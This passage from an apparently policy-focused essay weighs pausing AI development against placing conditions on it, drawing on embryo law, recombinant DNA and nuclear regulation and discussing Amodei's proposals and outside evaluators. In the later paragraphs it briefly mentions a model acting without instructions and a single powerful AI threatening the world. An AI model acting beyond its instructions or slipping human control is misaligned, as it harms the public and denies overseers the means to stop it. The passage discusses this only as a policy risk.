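The judgement about 2023 may be right, but the lack of serious harm is weak evidence for it. Fredrickson rejected the same reasoning when critics called the Asilomar pause unnecessary because no accident had followed. *Technology Speed Limits* dates from June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it could not take that attack into account.

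Past cases provide better evidence that early limits can do damage. Germany's 1990 embryo law very likely made mitochondrial donation a crime, although legislators were trying to prevent something else. After Austrians rejected their nuclear reactor, the country opened a coal-fired power station nearby. NIH, by contrast, relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safe. It could revise its own guidelines, whereas changing the German law takes an act of parliament. Early limits on AI would therefore be less dangerous if a regulator could loosen them without new legislation.

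### Conditions as the realistic aim

Others think governments should let development continue and attach conditions to it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and its benefits are so large. It proposes laws on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and the speed of development. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and believes regulation can change a technology by rewarding some uses and punishing others.

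British embryo research, recombinant DNA and the Cambridge laboratories all support placing conditions on use, because in each case the research continued under rules that lasted for decades. This approach also suits many of AI's present harms, such as fake nude images, because the harm depends on what people do with a model.

Such conditions work less well if the model itself is the danger, because someone could steal it or it could act without instructions. Nuclear regulation could tolerate some failure because the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of power stations. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world, in which case rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would still be inadequate. Conditions would then have to apply before and during training.

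Amodei's proposals would partly achieve this. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. But these evaluators are more like inspectors than a research ethics committee, which can refuse to let a study begin. Their findings could stop a training run only if the company agreed or a government gave someone the power to block it.
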